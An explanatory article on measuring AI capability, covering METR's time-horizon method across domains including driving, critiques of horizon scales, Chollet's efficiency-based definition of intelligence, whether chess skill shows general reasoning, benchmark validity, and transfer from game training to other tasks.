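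An AI model can perform very differently on tasks that take people about the same time. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance of success was therefore a poor description of most of those tasks, and a user couldn't predict from a task's length which group it would fall into.

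### Nine benchmarks in minutes

METR's original tasks nearly all involved software. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the measure more widely, using nine existing benchmarks. For many of these, METR had only each model's total score, so it assumed β was 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce that score. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 15 minutes and the other half take four hours. A model with a one-hour horizon should score 50%, and a model with a two-hour horizon about 61%. METR also corrected for guessing on multiple-choice questions.

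Models of that period had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no area in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

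The short horizons for computer use may be due in large part to one weak subskill. In a sample of failed attempts at OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks, its creators found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters, even when the model had planned the steps correctly. A model that plans well could therefore have a horizon of only a minute or two because it clicks badly. METR adds that inaccurate clicking might not explain the poor results on the other benchmark, WebArena, where models could read the structure of a web page as text.

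Some of the human times are rough. For one set of mathematics problems, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. He based the times for competitive programming on his own practice for job interviews: eight minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. A slower programmer would have made every model's horizon look longer. METR also lengthened the human times on some benchmarks to account for tasks people failed. People completed about 72% of the OSWorld tasks, so METR divided their times by 0.72.

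### Why driving needed a different method

A programming task ends with a solution that either works or doesn't, but a drive produces no solution to check, and the car can fail at any moment. METR therefore measured driving by the average distance between disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the system. The data came from a website that combines surveys with two tracking apps. METR converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and weighted the two kinds of road equally.

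If failures occur at a constant rate, with an average of k minutes between them, the chance of driving for t minutes without a failure is e^(−t/k). This chance falls to one half when t is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. So a system that averages 100 minutes between disengagements has a horizon of about 69 minutes.

A car's horizon is in minutes, like a software horizon, but it mostly shows how reliable the car is from one minute to the next. METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it into independent parts. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An hour's drive is closer to that series of problems than to an hour of debugging, because what a car does at one junction rarely affects the next.

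A drive takes an hour because of the distance and the speed limit, whereas a hard programming problem takes an hour because a person has to think. METR reports a suggestion that chess engines plausibly have time horizons of years, presumably because a person would need that long to find moves as good as theirs. It would make little sense to conclude that engines are thousands of times better at chess than Tesla's software is at driving.

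The definition of failure matters even more. If only crashes that injure someone count as failures, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would give it a horizon of about 34,000 hours at 30 miles per hour, and the human drivers in its comparison would have a horizon of about 6,000 hours. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but couldn't include it because Waymo doesn't publish the data the method needs. Tesla's figures are also biased, since owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well.

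A 50% success rate is also a strange standard for a car. If failures occur at a constant rate, a car with a one-hour horizon at that standard has a 1% chance of failing within the first 52 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons even for software, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### When longer tasks aren't harder

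The method only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. METR measured the strength of this relationship for each model with β, and left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had a β below 0.25. At 0.25, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%.

Video length is a poor measure of how hard it is for a model to answer questions about a video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but that figure reflects the weak effect of length more than the model's skill. METR suspected that long stretches of irrelevant footage might be hiding a relationship between length and difficulty, so it ran another model on 3,000 questions annotated with the relevant parts of each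 video. It again found little or no relationship, probably because a question about a long video needs no more steps than one about a short video.

Price was no better a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's pay didn't significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it.

METR was right to leave out such tasks, because a horizon for them would be meaningless. But this means it found exponential growth only among tasks on which human time measures difficulty, plus driving. The other tasks can't be put on the same scale, and nobody knows what share of useful work they make up. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, mostly use skills that none of the nine benchmarks tests.

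### Does every doubling mean the same?

Doubling a time horizon can be a somewhat different achievement from one domain to another, even in theory, although METR's comparison of growth rates treats doublings as similar. Suppose one system has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour software task and another has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour drive. If both horizons double, METR's formulas give the first a 65% chance of success at one hour and the second a 71% chance. After five doublings, the first fails about 5% of the time and the second about 2%.

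Doublings also differ in difficulty within software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If other fields have similar flat stretches, a fast doubling time in one field might only mean that its models are crossing such a stretch.

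Lewis (2026) makes the objection more broadly in *General capability*. To tell whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, researchers would need a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. In his view, no existing measure of AI capability has that property. A horizon is measured in equal units of human time, but Fithian's result shows that these aren't equal units of difficulty for a machine.

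The growth rates are less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) treated each human time as uncertain, and doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's timed workers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error wouldn't affect the growth rate, because multiplying every human time by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would also change the slope.

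The choice of tasks can also change the slope. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

### Where the horizon stood in November 2026

By the spring of 2026, METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published results on a new set that included much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that horizons on mostly software tasks doubled about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour for the best models in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

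METR also tried tasks that require judgement, where success is harder to check. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on checkable software tasks evidently doesn't mean that a model can do whatever a person can do in 27 hours, or even in much less time.

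OpenAI's records of its own research work give a lower figure. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR's curve would put the 50% point at a little over two hours. The two success rates had been 23% and 13% in March, so the agents were improving quickly on this work too.

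In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the critic Ramez Naam argues that the gap is large and growing. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Forecasts based on METR's scale give lengths 33 and 41 times greater, but those forecasts aren't METR's own measurements. They convert a score on a different index into a horizon. The scales also time different people. METR times people who are new to a project, and by Naam's account it expected that specialists might be up to ten times faster. A task that takes METR's freelancer five hours might therefore take an OpenAI researcher 30 minutes, and a model that can do it would have a horizon of at least five hours on METR's scale and half an hour on the other.

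That could account for much of the gap, but not for the differences within OpenAI's own work. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved starting a training run, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The three groups may differ in length, but with a β of 0.6, the hardest group would have to take people about 16 times as long as the easiest to produce that spread.

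## Does success at one game show general capability?

OpenAI's agents do well at some parts of AI research and badly at others, so their success at one part is a poor guide to how well they will do at another. Early AI researchers expected success at chess to be a better guide, because they thought a machine could play chess well only if it could think well about almost anything.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI, wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. They allowed that someone might find a device as different from the mind as the wheel is from the leg, but they saw no such device in prospect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program would ever be able to beat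 everyone at chess but do nothing else. He thought a program that good would be generally intelligent and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 and couldn't talk about anything. It was much closer to the wheel.

### Where the expectation went wrong

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, attributes the mistake to reasoning in the wrong direction, from skill at chess to general abilities (*On the Measure of Intelligence*, 2019). In 1973 Newell had listed what people do when they play chess, including reasoning, searching, remembering, planning and several kinds of learning. Chollet accepts that list for people, who can use those abilities to learn chess and much else. But a machine that plays chess needn't have them, because there may be another way to win, such as the very fast search that Deep Blue used. In Chollet's view,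 Deep Blue's builders had learned how to build a chess machine, and neither the machine nor that knowledge was useful beyond similar board games.

Some people say that critics who deny that success at one game shows general capability are changing the standard after a machine has met it. The historian Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer managed something new, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Another argument is that everyone would call a person who beat the world champion very bright, so we should say the same of a machine that does it.

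Chollet argues that a person's win at chess and Deep Blue's win are evidence of different things. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and can use the same ability to learn other things. In Deep Blue's case, the engineers did the learning. They could have built something else, but their program could only play chess.

### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet then generalises from Deep Blue to any task that developers know about in advance. He argues that they can "buy" as much skill at it as they like, in either of two ways.

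One way a system can succeed at a task without general capability is through built-in knowledge. A programmer can write an answer for every question a chatbot is likely to get, and nobody would call the chatbot intelligent for giving those answers.

Training data can also produce skill without general capability, though this is harder to notice because the program really does learn. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has met, together with a good response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and reuses that response. This program hardly generalises at all. But for a video game, developers can generate unlimited practice and fill the store so densely that it always contains a situation similar enough for the response to work.

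His real example is OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win within days. OpenAI Five could also play only a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

A high score on a known task can come from the system's ability to learn, its developers' knowledge, or a lot of practice, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them. Chollet concludes that researchers should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills.

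### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks, taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the test departs from what it practised. Leaving out some detail, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

"Priors" are the part of a solution that the system contains before training. "Experience" is the relevant new information it receives during training. If two systems reach the same skill at an equally difficult task, but one needed twice as much information from priors and experience combined, that system gets half the score.

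Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a good solution differs from the simplest one that fits the training examples. Suppose a program has to label points on a line, and its two training examples are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, because the right label is true. A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right, but it would need more storage than the simple rule, which was enough to fit the training examples.

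A system that starts with a complete solution scores close to zero however well it plays, because it has nothing left to work out. Deep Blue would therefore score low on this measure despite its strength at chess.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method exists for finding that length. Chollet treats the formula as something to approximate.

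A bigger difficulty in comparing chess with driving is that Chollet multiplies each task's contribution by a value, which someone has to choose so that skill at one task counts fairly against skill at another. He says this choice is subjective. His definition improves the comparison of two learners on the same tasks, but it can't determine how much skill at chess equals a given amount of skill at driving.

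He does give a reason to treat chess and driving differently as evidence. A system shows "local" generalisation when it handles new cases of a familiar kind, such as a chess position that nobody has reached before. It shows "broad" generalisation when it handles situations its makers couldn't have foreseen across a whole activity. One of his examples is a car that can drive anywhere a person can. Developers can achieve local generalisation with enough data, so unrestricted driving would be better evidence of flexibility than any level of success at chess. Waymo's record on mapped city streets falls in between, because the company chooses the streets but doesn't control everything that happens on them.

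### When nobody built the player for chess

Chollet's argument is strongest against chess engines. A language model has no chess search or hand-written evaluation, and its developers built it to do many other things. If it plays well, by his formula it deserves far more credit than Deep Blue, because it started with less built-in knowledge of chess and had to learn more by itself. A win by such a model shows some general capability, because the model has to follow rules, keep track of a changing board and look ahead with the same machinery it uses to answer letters.

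How much a language model's skill at chess shows about its general capability depends on how much chess was in its training data, which outsiders rarely know. The chess strength of the 2023 model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct seems to come largely from memorised games, and newer models' trouble with random boards suggests that part of their skill also comes from training data.

A fairer test would use a game invented after the model's training ended, and give every player the same rules and the same amount of practice. Chollet built a similar test from puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The solver has to work out the rule and gets three attempts to apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 private so developers couldn't prepare for them. He also avoided words,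 arrows and anything else people have to be taught.

In 2019 Chollet thought that deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, had produced only local generalisation. Test scores have since risen sharply. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports 98.5% on the original ARC-AGI test, 95.0% on its successor and 99.9% on the third version, ARC-AGI-3, which puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the third version. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, said that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and stressed how efficiently it learned.

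This is much more direct evidence of general learning ability than a chess win would be, because Astra couldn't have practised in those environments. It still covers a limited range of tasks. Chollet wanted experiments to establish how well the scores on any such benchmark predict success at real-world tasks.

### What chess skill reveals about people

People who are better at chess tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but the link is weak. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. It compared chess skill with four abilities: reasoning about new problems, knowledge gained from experience, short-term memory and mental speed. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.25 and averaged 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

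A correlation of 0.24 means that test scores account for about 6% of the variation in chess skill (0.24 squared). If both follow a bell curve and you pick two people at random from such a sample, the one with the higher test score will be the better player about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation between reasoning and chess skill was higher among young players (0.32) than adults (0.11). It was also higher among unranked players (0.32) than ranked players (0.14), who tend to be more skilled.

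According to Medical Xpress (2016), Burgoyne suggested that this may be because strong players are all fairly bright, which leaves little difference in intelligence for a study to detect. He compared them with the best basketball players, few of whom are short, but whose height has almost no correlation with points scored. In the five studies that reported full IQ scores, the average was 120.5, well above the general population's 100, but the scores were about as spread out as in the population, which fits his explanation poorly. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued instead that long practice builds up specialised knowledge, which gradually takes over from general ability. Chase and Simon's chunks would be an example of such knowledge. The averages can't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

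These are the figures as first published. In a correction to *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) adjusted the analysis for measurements that weren't independent of one another.

Even a strong correlation between chess skill and test scores in people wouldn't have to hold in machines. It is measured among people who all have human memories and limited time to practise, and who all had to learn the game from nothing. Under those conditions, someone who reasons well should improve faster, so chess skill and test scores rise together. None of those conditions applies to a chess engine. Its developers can make it stronger by giving it a faster computer, which wouldn't improve its score on a vocabulary test.

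In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) raises the same doubt about language models. Psychologists have good evidence of how reasoning relates to memory, knowledge and mental speed in people, but reasoning may relate to them differently in a language model. He would still begin with the human pattern and revise it where necessary, because people who hear that a model "reasons" will understand the word as they would for a person and expect the model to have the related abilities.

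### Excellent mathematics, amateur chess

Burgoyne and colleagues found that chess skill correlated more strongly with numerical ability (0.35) than with verbal ability (0.19) or visual and spatial ability (0.13). Someone who expected machines to resemble people might therefore expect a model that is brilliant at mathematics to be good at chess.

GPT-6 Astra is very good at mathematics. OpenAI reports that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems, compared with 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has also contributed to research. Mathematicians already knew that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 240 apart, and Astra helped to reduce that number to 186.

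The model plays chess at the level of a good amateur. ChessBench LLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, the public leaderboard of full games, estimates its strength at 1763 on the FIDE scale. The model has won 22 games, drawn 11 and lost 28. Burgoyne and colleagues note that players rated above 2000 usually count as experts. A player rated 1763 would be expected to score about 1% of the points against a grandmaster rated 2500.

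That estimate is rough because the leaderboard's margin of error for Astra corresponds to FIDE ratings between about 1675 and 1920, and the conversion to the FIDE scale relies on a survey of players. The person who runs ChessBench LLM expects language models to do worse against people, who are better at finding a weakness and exploiting it repeatedly. OpenAI's mathematics figure is Astra's best at any level of effort, while the chess rating comes from one fixed setting. More effort might narrow the gap, although it didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would probably still rate below grandmaster level after either adjustment.

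A person could easily have the same profile. Many excellent mathematicians play chess badly because they never took it up. The comparison with Astra is inexact, because its training data almost certainly included more chess games and books than any grandmaster has seen. But reading about a game is different from practising it, and OpenAI hasn't said how much practice the model had, if any.

The rating also depends on whether the player includes the tools Astra can use. Astra can write and install software, so it could presumably set up a chess engine and beat any human player. ChessBench LLM measures Astra's unaided play.

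The opposite profile is far more common. Eubos, a chess engine the leaderboard uses as a fixed reference point, has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other, but it can't read a mathematics problem. If chess measured general capability, Eubos would rank above a model that has helped prove new theorems.

### From a score to a claim

Calling a chess winner intelligent means inferring a capability from a score, and that inference needs its own evidence. Psychologists have studied this problem, which they call validity, for most of a century because they cannot observe a person's intelligence directly either.

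*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this work to AI. It stresses that validity depends on the claim as well as the test, so the same chess rating may be good evidence for one claim and useless for another. The paper distinguishes five kinds of validity. The right-hand column applies each to the use of chess as a test of reasoning.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Applied to chess |
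|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers all the relevant cases | Does chess call on every important sort of reasoning? |
| Criterion | Scores agree with an accepted standard or predict later results | Do better players also do better on established reasoning tests? |
| Construct | The test measures the intended capability and nothing else | Do wins come from reasoning, or from remembered games? |
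| External | Results hold in other settings | Would the model play as well against people, or with a different prompt? |
| Consequential | Acting on the scores has good effects | What happens if a company gives the winner a job that needs judgement? |

Construct validity has three parts. Structural validity means that the test reflects the capability's internal structure, including its separate subskills. Convergent validity means that scores rise and fall with other measures of the same capability. Discriminant validity means that scores do not simply track something else, such as memory. Many researchers use "construct validity" more loosely, to cover nearly all the types of validity listed here.

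Success at one game can't show general capability, Freiesleben explains, because a test that uses just one narrow task leaves out most of what "reasoning" means. In the leading theory of human abilities, reasoning is a pattern across many of these tasks, including continuing a number series, checking a logical argument and planning several steps ahead. It is also expected to be linked to other abilities, such as working memory. Psychologists call this map of relations a nomological network.

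The same objection applies to larger benchmarks. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare them to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that supposedly contains everything in the world. A finite building can't hold everything, and they argue that a finite set of test items, however large, can't represent "language understanding" or "visual understanding" in general.

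Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well benchmark designers deal with such problems. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, all from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that:

- 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- 61% treated it as a combination of several abilities.
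- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.
- 16% used statistical tests or gave margins of error when comparing models.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences, and a second expert checked only 46 of the 445 papers. Even with moderate errors in the figures, the problem would still be serious, because almost half of the designers gave readers no reason to believe that a high score on their benchmark showed the ability it was named for.

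Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and several of them fit chess well. One is to separate the ability being tested from everything else a test item requires. A model that misreads the notation, as some did in *ChessQA*, will lose games for reasons unrelated to planning. Another is to check whether the answers were already in the training data. A third is to study the errors, because a model's rating reflects how well it looks ahead if it loses by overlooking threats, but mostly reflects memory if it loses by forgetting where its bishop is.

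### "It wins at chess, so it is a strong reasoner"

Salaudeen and colleagues evaluate a claim by asking three questions. Is the claim about something people can measure directly, or about an abstract capability? Did the test measure what the claim is about? If not, does the score predict it directly, or only through an intermediate capability?

They use GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, as an example. A high score is fairly good evidence that a model can answer other questions of that type. Claiming that the model can answer scientific questions in general would require showing that GPQA scores predict results elsewhere, such as in real graduate exams. Claiming that it has general reasoning ability requires evidence for all five kinds of validity, and much of that evidence doesn't exist. GPT-6 Astra's 96% on a selected set of GPQA questions doesn't provide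 it, because a higher score on the same test doesn't show how the model performs on other tasks.

The same method works for chess. Take Gemini 4 Carbon, the highest-rated language model on ChessBench LLM in November 2026, with seven wins, five losses and a draw. People might use that record to support any of these claims, from the most modest to the most ambitious:

1. **It will keep getting similar results against similar opponents.** The test measured exactly this, so the main worry is that thirteen games are few.
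2. **It would hold its own against people rated about 2130.** This is the leaderboard's FIDE estimate, but the model earned it against programs. Someone needs to arrange games against people.
3. **It is good at chess puzzles.** Puzzles are a separate measurement, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that the two can disagree.
4. **It will be good at mathematics.** The claim needs evidence that chess ratings predict mathematics scores across many models. Astra has the lower chess rating of the two and a nearly perfect mathematics score, so a chess rating clearly isn't a ceiling on mathematical ability.
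5. **It is a strong reasoner.** Reasoning is a construct, so this claim needs the most evidence and has the least.

The fifth claim has problems with each part of construct validity. Chess tests whether a player can look ahead when the rules are fixed and everything is visible, but not other parts of reasoning, such as weighing unreliable evidence or noticing that a question rests on a false assumption. The rating would also have to agree with other tests of reasoning, but it puts gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct above GPT-5.6 Sol, which is evidence against such agreement. The wins must not come mainly from memory either, and the results on random boards suggest that memory matters a lot for some models.

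How much this matters depends on how the claim is used. Salaudeen and colleagues would accept weaker evidence of reasoning for a model that solves puzzle games than for one that sorts patients by urgency. A chess club looking for a practice opponent needs only the first claim, but a hospital would need the fifth, and should ignore the chess rating and test the model on cases like its own.

Losing at chess doesn't show that a model reasons badly either. The model might lose because it misreads the board or proposes an illegal move. GPT-6 Astra lost 28 of its 61 games, but its work on prime numbers shows that it can reason.

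## Does learning one game improve performance at other tasks?

Good chess players tend to score slightly higher on reasoning tests, but that correlation doesn't show whether chess improved their reasoning or whether good reasoners took up chess. A training experiment is a more direct test. If chess and mathematics share a subskill, and practising chess strengthens it, people who learn chess should also get better at mathematics.

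Psychologists call this effect transfer. Near transfer occurs between closely related tasks, such as driving different models of car, while far transfer occurs between loosely related ones, such as Latin and mathematics. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) starts from an old theory that transfer depends on how many elements two tasks share, which implies that far transfer should be rare. Even near transfer can be incomplete. Other researchers have found that expertise carries over only partly from cardiology to neurology, or from one chess opening to another.

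Two tasks may share skills even if learning one doesn't improve performance at the other. Planning ahead might be useful in both chess and mathematics, for example, but chess lessons might do little to improve it and mostly teach pupils to recognise common arrangements of pieces, which is no use in mathematics.

### Chess lessons and schoolwork

Sala and Gobet combined studies that compared children who had chess lessons with children who didn't. *Your move*, a paper on chess and mathematics scores, reports that their analysis covered 24 studies, with 2,788 young people in the chess groups and 2,433 in the control groups. On average, the chess groups scored 0.34 standard deviations higher, which would put a typical chess pupil ahead of about 63% of the control group. The advantage was 0.38 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in literacy.

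Nearly all of these studies, however, used passive control groups, whose members continued with their usual lessons. This is a weakness because children who start chess also get an exciting new activity and an enthusiastic instructor, and their teachers may expect them to improve. An active control group does some other new activity, so both groups get these benefits. Only one of the chess studies had such a group, and that study found an effect of just 0.10.

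Studies of other kinds of training show how much the control group matters. Music lessons had an effect of 0.25 compared with passive control groups and 0.03 compared with active ones. For exercises that train working memory, the effects were 0.18 and 0.05. But those exercises improved performance on other memory tasks (near transfer) by about 0.45 with either kind of control group.

*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports two experiments with active control groups in Italian primary schools. In the first, 53 pupils had 25 hours of chess lessons, 82 had the same amount of draughts, and 98 had only their normal lessons. All took a six-question mathematics test before and after. Adjusted for age and earlier scores, the average final scores were 1.64 for chess, 1.75 for draughts and 1.83 for normal lessons, and the differences were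 small enough to be due to chance.

In the second experiment, one class spent 15 hours on chess and another 15 hours on Go, in place of some mathematics and science lessons. The chess class averaged 2.30, the Go class 1.63, and a class with normal lessons 2.60. Each activity had only one class, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of a game from other differences between the classes.

Both experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit. But Sala and Gobet also describe a much larger English trial, in which 1,965 pupils had a year of chess lessons and 1,900 didn't. One year after the lessons ended, the two groups did equally well in public examinations in mathematics, science and literacy. The trial had no active control group, which would normally make chess look more useful than it is. An early benefit could have faded before the examinations. *The Effects of Chess Instruction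 on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*, a review of the research, concludes that chess lessons are associated with better mathematics results in the short term but not in the long term.

### One method, three networks

AlphaZero became stronger than the best existing programs at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, using essentially the same learning method for all three. But DeepMind trained a separate neural network for each game, starting each one from random values. The network that learned chess couldn't play Go, because it could only take in a chessboard and choose chess moves.

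AlphaZero's learning method worked for several games, but each trained network could play only one of them. Its success doesn't show whether the games share subskills. Researchers could test this by starting a shogi network with the weights of a trained chess network and checking whether it learns faster than one that starts with random weights.

### Language models that improved at mathematics

A language model uses the same network for every task, so training on a game could change how it performs other tasks. Since 2025, several groups have trained small models on games and tested them on other tasks, though none of the experiments described here tested driving. The groups mostly used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward.

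In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a version of poker with only three cards. Each model learned by playing against itself, then took eight tests unrelated to the games, six in mathematics and two covering science and other academic subjects. For comparison, the researchers trained copies of the models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table shows average scores on the eight tests.

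| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The three "Base" models, which hadn't had the usual training in following instructions, gained between 8 and 10.5 percentage points from self-play. The other two gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. The DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason step by step, is probably the closest parallel to schoolchildren, who practise solving problems every day whether or not they learn chess.

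In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images as well as text, on two games. One was Snake, in which two snakes compete for apples on a grid, and the other involved judging how far an object had been rotated. After training, the model's average score rose from 44.8% to 57.1% on geometry problems and from 54.9% to 81.7% on arithmetic about pictures of coloured blocks. Its score on other mathematics problems with pictures rose much less, from 47.7% to 50.6%. On general tests of vision, it did about as well as before.

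Learning Snake helped most with math questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while learning the rotation game helped most with questions about angles and lengths. Each game seems to have helped with the questions that most resembled it, which is some of the best evidence for shared subskills. It also means that the transfer was between more similar tasks than "from Snake to mathematics" suggests.

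Xie and colleagues also compared their model with MM-Eureka, a version of the same starting model that other researchers had trained on mathematics. The game-trained model scored 28.7 points higher in geometry, but nearly all of that lead came from one of the two geometry tests, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8% and the starting model scored 45.6%. MM-Eureka scored slightly higher than the game-trained model on the other test. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have destroyed the model's knowledge of geometry, so MM-Eureka may have given its answers on the first test in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

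### Tests that didn't improve

Other experiments found narrower benefits. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports on a model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that learned either Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares, or a simplified Tetris. The comparison was with the same model before training:

| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, described in text | 64.7% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
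| Stacking blocks, two-dimensional version | 9.0% | 29.5% | 15.2% |
| Shopping on a simulated website | 7.0% | 19.1% | 13.4% |
| School mathematics | 89.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Database queries | 25.0% | 17.5% | 19.8% |

Both versions of the block-stacking task require planning, but training on Sokoban improved performance only on the two-dimensional one. The model may therefore have become better at reading layouts rather than at planning. The school mathematics test left little room for improvement, but the database test left plenty, and both game-trained models did worse on it.

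*Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer was uneven even between games. Spatial games, such as exploring a map, transferred best. For some games, training on other games helped more than training on the game itself.

Chess has given mixed results too. In *ChessArena*, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on conversations about chess and on material from games between models, and then rewarded it for moves that Stockfish rated highly. Its chess rating on their scale rose from 1335 to 1776. They also trained a copy of the original model on mathematics alone, which gives a useful comparison:

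| Test | Before | Chess training | Mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 25.9% | 48.0% | 28.0% |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 18.6% | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 41.3% | 39.8% | 42.4% |
| CruxEval (working out what code does) | 73.3% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 85.2% | 83.6% | 85.5% |

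Chess training nearly doubled the model's score on logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. It made little difference elsewhere. The gain on AIME, a mathematics test with 30 problems, was about a fifth of a problem. On programming tests, the finished chess model did no better on LiveCodeBench and slightly worse on BigCodeBench, although Liu and colleagues write that chess training improved programming. The LiveCodeBench score did rise, from 28.2% to 30.5%, when they added chess to a mixture of mathematics and programming exercises.

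### What did the models learn?

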